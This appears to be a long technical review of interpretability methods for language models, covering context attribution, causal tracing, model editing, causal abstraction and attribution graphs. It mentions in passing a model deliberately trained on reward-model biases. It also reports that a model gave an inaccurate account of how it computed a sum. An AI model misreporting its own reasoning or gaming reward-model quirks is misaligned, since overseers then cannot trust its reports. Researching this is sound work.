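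Even an irrelevant passage can keep a model from using what it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded learned answers in over 60% of cases after an unrelated passage was added. But *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 92% of answers to known questions came from the weights when the passage was unrelated. The two figures measure different things, because the first counts changed answers and the second comes from a classifier trained to identify which source the model used.

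The same classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt when the passage and the weights both contained the correct answer. Deletion cannot easily confirm this, because the model can still answer correctly from its weights once the passage is gone. The passage and the weights are redundant, like two training documents that state the same fact. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the usual tests of context attribution measure how well scores predict the effects of removing context. A low score for the passage would therefore do well on these tests, even if the model had taken the answer from the passage.

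Changing the passage is more informative than deleting it. If a researcher replaces the correct answer in the passage with a false one and the model repeats it, the passage can evidently determine the output. However, the false answer introduces a conflict with the model's learned knowledge that was not in the original prompt, so the model may process the edited prompt differently. Some attention heads promote answers from the prompt and others promote answers from learned knowledge, but *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

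### Attention weights as a shortcut

A model computes attention weights every time it runs, so researchers can use them to score the parts of a prompt without deleting anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with high attention weights were the ones that mattered to the prediction. Most of their networks were recurrent, meaning they process text one word at a time, and had a single attention layer before the final prediction.

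The rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects was about 0.3 for film reviews, and between 0.05 and 0.14 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. One likely reason for these low correlations is that a recurrent network mixes information from surrounding words into each position before it applies attention, so a high weight on a position may not reflect the importance of the word there. In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent one. Transformers also mix information between positions, in every layer.

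In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but both gave a predicted score of 0.01. They argued that attention could not explain the prediction if such different weights produced the same result.

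In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace's result shows only that other explanations are possible. Jain and Wallace had also chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. On some tasks, attention hardly mattered. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for classifying news only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task is weak evidence about attention in general.

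Wiegreffe and Pinter then supplied attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. When detecting diabetes in medical notes, this network scored 0.75 with the original network's weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. But on a second medical task, the weights from the differently trained model worked just as well as the originals.

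Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the first experiment, which found that attention only weakly matched the effect of removing a word. This finding is the part of the dispute most relevant to context attribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know how much each input token mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as input gradients.

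Tests of attention on newer models give mixed results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but much worse on Phi-3-mini. In one set of agent conversations, *Tokengeist* found that ContextCite did better than attention on two of four models. Researchers can use attention to choose which sources to delete first, but they have to check its reliability for each model.

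### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, raise a more general objection. They consider methods that score the features of an input, such as a person's income in a loan application, and that have two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a chosen baseline, such as the training data.
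- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.

Two models with one feature each show the problem. Suppose the feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model F outputs the feature's value. Model G outputs three times the feature if the feature is at most 0.5, and 2 minus the feature otherwise. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly from 1 increases F's output and decreases G's.

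The theorem extends this to models with many features. It concerns questions about how the output responds when one feature changes within a small interval around its current value. It has these conditions:

1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and the baseline includes values outside the interval.
2. The possible models include ones that show either of the behaviours in question inside the interval and are piecewise linear, meaning made of flat pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.
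3. The method is complete and linear, and the user relies only on its score for that feature.

Under these conditions, no test based on the score can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity (how reliably it detects a behaviour that is present) and specificity (how reliably it recognises that the behaviour is absent) add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof uses the same idea as the example, that changing a model far from the current input can give its feature any score without affecting the model's behaviour near that input.

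Bilodeau and colleagues also tested these methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, because a worst-case result does not show that the methods fail on ordinary models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

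The theorem does not directly cover ContextCite. A source is either in the prompt or absent, while the theorem needs a feature with a range of values, and ContextCite's weights need not add up to the total change in the output. The theorem also leaves open what a researcher can learn by running the model on changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random tests detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

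1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report a change that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests detect the change 92% of the time. For ten features that may change together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 tests.

Direct testing is often more practical for retrieved memories, because there are only a few of them and each is either present or absent. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied retrieve one, three or four cases per task, which gives 2, 8 or 16 possible sets. Computing the probability of the original output for every set would show the effect of any deletion from that prompt, including the combined effect of deleting several cases. Thirty cases would give more than a billion sets, so a researcher would have to choose which combinations to test.

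## Changing activations inside the network

When a model answers a factual question and its prompt contains only that question, the answer depends on associations in its weights. Deleting text from the prompt cannot identify those associations, so researchers change the model's activations while it processes the prompt and measure how the answer changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded in another run. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to a value from an unrelated prompt.

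An older approach was to train a classifier to detect a concept in the activations. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) points out that this reveals little about whether the concept affects the model's predictions.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. To find where a model recalls the location of the Space Needle, they ran it three times:

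1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numerical codes for the tokens of the building's name. The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there without further changes.

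Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restoration run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

For a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, for example, its indirect effect would be 0.4, or 43% of the total.

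Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation had a strong effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

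Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. Restoring a single layer's output usually has little effect, so researchers restore a block of neighbouring layers, and the result points to a range of layers rather than one.

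*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on four newer models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The same two places stood out in all four. The effect at the subject was weaker in the ones that fill in masked words, which suggests that they spread recall more widely.

### Recall in stages

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how information travels between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers, so information could not pass directly from those tokens to the last one in those layers.

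Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three stages. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they would be:

1. Early MLP layers add many properties of Beats Music to the activation at the last token of its name.
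2. The last token of the prompt receives information about the relation, "is owned by".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right property, "Apple", from the subject's activation.

To see what the first stage adds, the researchers converted the subject's activations into words, using the part of the model that normally produces its output. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The model therefore retrieves many associations for a name, some of them wrong, and most do not appear in its answer.

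The third stage followed this pattern in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads' weights often contained the link between the subject and the property, so a model stores facts in these weights as well as in its MLP layers.

### Where information passes and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by editing weights. Their method, ROME, changes one MLP layer so that the model associates a subject with a new property, for example the Space Needle with Paris. The edits worked, and the researchers took this as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts.

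If so, the best layer to edit for a given fact should be the one tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at several layers, one at a time, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new, false answer. They calculated how much of the variation in editing success they could predict.

| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of the variation explained |
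|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually change. Edits at layer 6, the default for ROME on GPT-J, were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

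The mismatch makes sense because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 4 to 8 together add 5 units in favour of "Seattle" and layer 12 adds nothing. Tracing would identify layers 4 to 8. But an edit that makes layer 12 add 10 units in favour of "Paris" would override their contribution and change the answer. The edit's success therefore doesn't show that layer 12 stored the original fact.

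Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and still see some use for tracing. They think it identifies where activations carry information about a fact, which may not be where changing the weights would alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found where the original association is stored.

### Components that matter only together

Causal tracing restores components in a damaged run, while ablation removes them from an intact one. The two can give opposite results when components interact. For example, if either of two components can supply the correct answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but removing one has no effect because the other still supplies it.

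| | Either component is enough | Both components are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one from the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring one in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |

The first row matches the leave-one-out effects of two training documents, and the second row reverses them. Causal tracing can thus miss an essential component and give a high score to one the model could do without. Running both tests distinguishes the two cases for a pair of components, but larger groups require testing many combinations.

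In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for small sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's name normally and, in the other layers, inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those other layers to process her name normally.

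The sets contained about six layers on average in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token codes as one layer. No single layer retrieved the typical fact. When given only the last activation in the set, Llama failed in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%.

A second search, which allowed later layers, found a different working set for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. In Llama, these alternative sets ended at layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the original sets. For about a third of the facts, combining the first part of one set with the last part of the other also worked.

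The search did not try every combination, so other sets of layers may also work. Hochman and colleagues also do not know whether the models use the alternative layers when nobody intervenes. When they changed what they inserted into the skipped layers, Llama's alternative sets ended at layer 18 instead of 14, so the location depends partly on the method. They suggest that editing can succeed at any necessary step of the computation, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing.

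### Later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. The paper compared each layer's direct and total effects on the raw score of the answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when the researchers remove the layer's output and let later layers react.

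In most layers, the total effect was smaller for most prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, the researchers removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. For middle layers, these reactions together made up for about 70% of the loss.

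If a layer with a backup adds 10 points to the answer's score, removing it lowers the score by only 3. A layer that adds 4 points and has no backup would look more important in the same experiment. The direct effect, in turn, understates the importance of layers that act through later ones. Early layers, for example, had almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

The developers of this model did not use dropout, the training method that earlier researchers had suspected of causing backups. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, which rewards backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that parts of a network sometimes fail during ordinary training, which would have a similar effect.

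When removing one component causes a backup to take over, researchers ask which of the two is responsible for the answer. The original run matters more for explaining an answer the model has already given, because the backup may have contributed little to it. Researchers also need to know what the backup can do if they want to predict whether the model would still give the answer without the first component.

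Layers counteract each other in ordinary runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven families of open models they examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposites. When the researchers made one layer's output stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed to match.

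An activation recorded at one layer may therefore contain information that the next layer removes. This pattern was absent in GPT-2, the main model in the first causal tracing experiments, so conclusions about individual layers in GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

### Heads that favour the prompt or the stored fact

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, some attention heads promote the fact and others promote the prompt's claim. Researchers can also intervene on these heads, as Yu and colleagues (2023) described. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the core result of earlier research on this competition. Strengthening or weakening these heads changed how often the model gave the factual answer and how often it gave the false one.

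Heads of this kind might show whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights when both contain it, which deletion cannot do. However, these heads can switch roles, so changing one may not reliably steer the model towards either source. *Memory vs. Context?* reports a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that the combined effect of several interventions does not always equal the sum of their separate effects.

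*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) suggests that the conflict begins before the model selects an answer. In early layers, attention from the subject's name to the passage suppresses the MLP layers that would otherwise supply the stored fact. When the researchers blocked this attention, the model's preference shifted strongly towards the stored answer. If the passage has already prevented recall, strengthening a later head that promotes stored facts may have little effect, because there is less for it to copy. The suppression was much weaker when the subject appeared in an image rather than in text.

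### Matching activations to concepts

Causal tracing copies whole activations, so it can't show exactly what they represent. If restoring one brings back "Seattle", the activation may have contained the city, or only the building's identity, which later layers then used to look up the city.

Causal abstraction is a way to test more specific claims. Researchers write a simple algorithm for a task and check whether part of the network behaves like one of its intermediate steps. Take the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". An algorithm could first record whether the giver was the first or the second person named, then output the other name. The test works as follows:

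1. Train a map that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which should represent the recorded step.
2. Run the network on two prompts and copy those numbers from one run into the other.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

The share of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or fold them.

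Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- The activations at every layer still identify the exact input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
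- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complex map can in effect recover the researchers' prompts from them, compute the algorithm's answer itself and produce activations that lead the network to that answer. The match then provides no evidence of how the network normally finds the answer.

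Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm for the Juana and Kristi task to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Complex maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose during training, roughly in line with the model's own ability, and came close to 100% only at the end.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is evidence that the network represents the concept linearly, but there is strong evidence that it represents some concepts in other ways, which a linear map could miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by connecting causally unrelated features, and so imitate a step the network does not perform. In one test, a map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether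 the verb was singular or plural.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complex map on names that were not used in training, its accuracy was low, so it had not captured a general rule. An ordinary test with new sentences but familiar names had not revealed this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that such tests become more important as the maps become more powerful. For example, if the algorithm checks whether a price lies between two limits, researchers could change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. According to the paper, the right restrictions on maps will probably also differ between tasks.

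Researchers can also repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its success is not evidence of anything the network learned. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm does not show where the network represents each step. To locate a step, researchers have to assign it to a separate part of the network and test that assignment.

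## Mapping the steps of a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers can build this graph without starting from a hypothesis, whereas activation patching and causal abstraction test an existing one, such as that a particular layer retrieves a fact.

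Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained and tested it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

### Building the graph

The individual neurons in a model's MLP layers make poor building blocks for such a diagram, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with units that are easier to recognise. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

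imitated MLP output at a layer = sum of (activation × output vector for that layer) over all features at that layer or earlier

Training penalised the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs. It also penalised feature activity, so that only a few features were active on any one token. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

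The imitation is imperfect. When the researchers ran an 18-layer research model with a transcoder in place of its MLP layers, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To explain a particular answer, they build a closer match for that one prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
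2. At every token and layer, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the imitated one.
3. Hold the attention weights at their recorded values. Do the same for normalisation, which rescales each token's stream before a layer uses it. The output now matches the original exactly.
4. Calculate the effect of each active feature on each later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the features and links that contribute little to the output.
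6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt.
7. Suppress each group in the original model and compare the results with the graph.

The effect in step 4 is

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of the contributions of every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. All the effects on t, including those from error terms and input tokens, add up to t's total input.

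Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so step 5 ranks features by their influence along every path to the output. If "say Austin" features supply half of the output's input, and Texas features supply 60% of the input to the "say Austin" features, that path counts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This calculation ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes (the features, tokens and error terms in the graph) and reduces the influence that the graph explains by about 20%.

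Researchers grouped the features by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word begins with D. Such groups make a graph readable, but they depend on the researcher's judgement.

Some of the agreement in step 7 also comes from the design of the tests. They keep attention fixed, so a feature's direct effect on the next one will almost certainly match the graph. The informative results are the changes further along the chain, especially the change in the model's answer.

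### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph. Dallas features activate Texas features, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and together these promote "Austin". Dallas features also have direct positive links to Austin features.

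Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When the capital-naming features were suppressed instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activation.

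The swap is good evidence that the Texas step can control the answer. It does not show how much the original answer depended on that step, because a strong California signal could override the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extended the test to 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated procedure found the middle step in 97 of the graphs, and a human check of the other three found it in two more. Suppressing the middle step lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised that probability, even on questions the model had first answered wrongly.

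A direct association may still contribute in such cases. *ADAG* (2026) traced the Dallas question in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Changing the activity of a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most likely answer at 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. A second route to Austin could explain this, but the change may also have been too weak to remove the first one.

### Adding 36 and 59

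Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph contains two main paths:

- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorised an addition table for single digits, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the one.

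Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The answer became 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The "6 + 9" feature also illustrates how a graph can contain a non-linear step. A feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold, and that input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Therefore

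input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. The model first needs features for particular combinations, such as "6 + 9", and a later feature can then group those that give the same result.

The same feature is active in text that contains no addition problem, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts 1995 as the year of publication, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998. A single learned association can thus affect answers that have almost no words in common.

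### What the frozen parts hide

The graph's arithmetic is linear because the researchers fix attention and normalisation at their values for one prompt. The only non-linear parts left are the features' thresholds, but these alone can make the effect of removing an input differ from the size of its link. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 3 receives 2 from each of two earlier features. Its activation is 4, and the graph shows two links of 2. Removing either input reduces the total to 2, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. Its activation therefore falls by 4, twice the size of the removed link. Removal effects are double counted in the same way when two documents are both necessary for a fact.

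Freezing attention hides more, because the graph then has no links for the effects of features on attention weights. Suppose a head's attention weight is 0.8 and the information it copies is worth 5 units, so the head contributes 4. Without a certain feature on the current token, the weight would have been only 0.1 and the contribution 0.5. That feature accounts for 3.5 of the 4 units, but the graph credits all 4 to the source of the information.

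In some prompts, the most important step is how the model chooses where to attend. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise links the letter B to the answer "B" but doesn't show how the model selected that option.

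The fixed values also apply to only one prompt. A new prompt has different attention weights, rescaling and error terms, so the model may not follow the same steps for Oakland as for Dallas, and researchers have to calculate a new graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the matched copy of the model to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point but becomes less accurate further away.

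Some weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they make an unreliable general map because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues had to filter out such links, which risks losing real cases in which one feature always prevents another from activating.

### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation of attention. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score between two tokens is

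score = Σ activation of feature i × activation of feature j × weight between i and j, plus bias and error terms

where i is a feature on the token that receives information and j is one on the token that supplies it. Because the formula multiplies the two activations, it credits pairs of features. With 200 active features on each token there would be 40,000 pairs.

The researchers also need to know how much each head contributes to a link. This is hard to calculate in the original graphs because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore extracted features from the residual stream at every layer and calculated links only between neighbouring layers. However, this makes effects through the MLP layers nonlinear, which can tie the results even more closely to one prompt.

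For the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" from these heads' attention scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, probably because other heads compensated, as later layers did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

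In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer to A or C. The researchers could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the links from the question.

Learned associations can also lie in how attention heads determine where to attend. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded to a match between the banana and colour features, and others to a mismatch. Haiku did not clearly retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

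The method explains attention scores more fully than it explains attention weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Researchers still have to search by hand for the features that kept attention away from those other tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the small set of signals that makes an attention head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from recognisable features and measures how much of the scores those features leave unexplained.

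*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. To account for 90% of a link, this version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs on average. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, so it is only indirect evidence about the original GPT-2.

### Missing steps

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples where the method worked, and even those graphs show only a small fraction of what the model computed.

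Error terms are one reason a graph may not trace an answer back to the prompt. They affect later features, but the graph has no links into them and researchers cannot interpret them. In one case, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words.

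A graph also normally leaves out inactive features, although suppressing a feature can determine the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. They are inactive when someone asks about Michael Jordan, so the graph for that question would omit an important reason the model answers. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

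Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. In twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active in all twelve. Two graphs may therefore contain the same association but appear to have nothing in common.

The cross-layer design can hide steps too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. It also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Leaving out these steps makes the graph easier to read, but less accurate if the original model uses such a loop.

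### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The sizes of these changes, regardless of direction, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graph.

The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and its matched copy. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short step, such as Dallas to Texas, than for a long chain. The researchers held attention fixed in these tests, so the graphs may be less accurate when attention can change.

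A common measure of quality is the replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error terms. For one sentence from a patent document, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduced a transcoder that chooses how many features to activate at each layer. Averaged over 100 prompts, it scored 0.04 higher than a version with the same total but a fixed number per layer. A high score means that error terms play a small part, but only interventions can test whether the original model follows the same steps.

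Researchers can now build these graphs for open models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 graphics processor takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used an open library to study how models process several languages. It froze attention patterns, as the original method does, so its graphs also don't show how the model computes those patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images.

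### From an association to its source

An attribution graph can identify associations a model uses in an answer, such as Dallas with Texas or 6 + 9 with a last digit of 5, but not the documents the model learned them from. This is easy to overlook because researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. In these studies, the texts came from public datasets and may not have been in the model's training data. They help show what a feature responds to, but a text can activate a feature without having helped create it.

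The "6 + 9" feature is active on sums, tables, citations and astronomical measurements. The model could have learned the association from any or all of these.

Lindsey and colleagues could go further with a model whose training they knew. Its developers had deliberately trained it to include chocolate in recipes even where it does not belong. This was one of several known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers in reinforcement learning. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

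Features representing these biases contributed only weakly, while ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, promoted chocolate more strongly. The researchers inferred that training had also tied chocolate directly to recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes mattered. The graph showed the two routes, but the researchers knew where the habit came from because they had a record of the training.

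Without such a record, researchers have to use another method to find the link to the data. Kowal and colleagues estimated which training examples affect a concept inside a model, and Chen and colleagues used retraining to confirm which samples speed up the formation of induction heads. To trace the Dallas–Texas association to its sources, researchers would need to make a similar estimate for the features involved, then retrain the model without the documents identified by that estimate.

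## Asking the model what drove its answer

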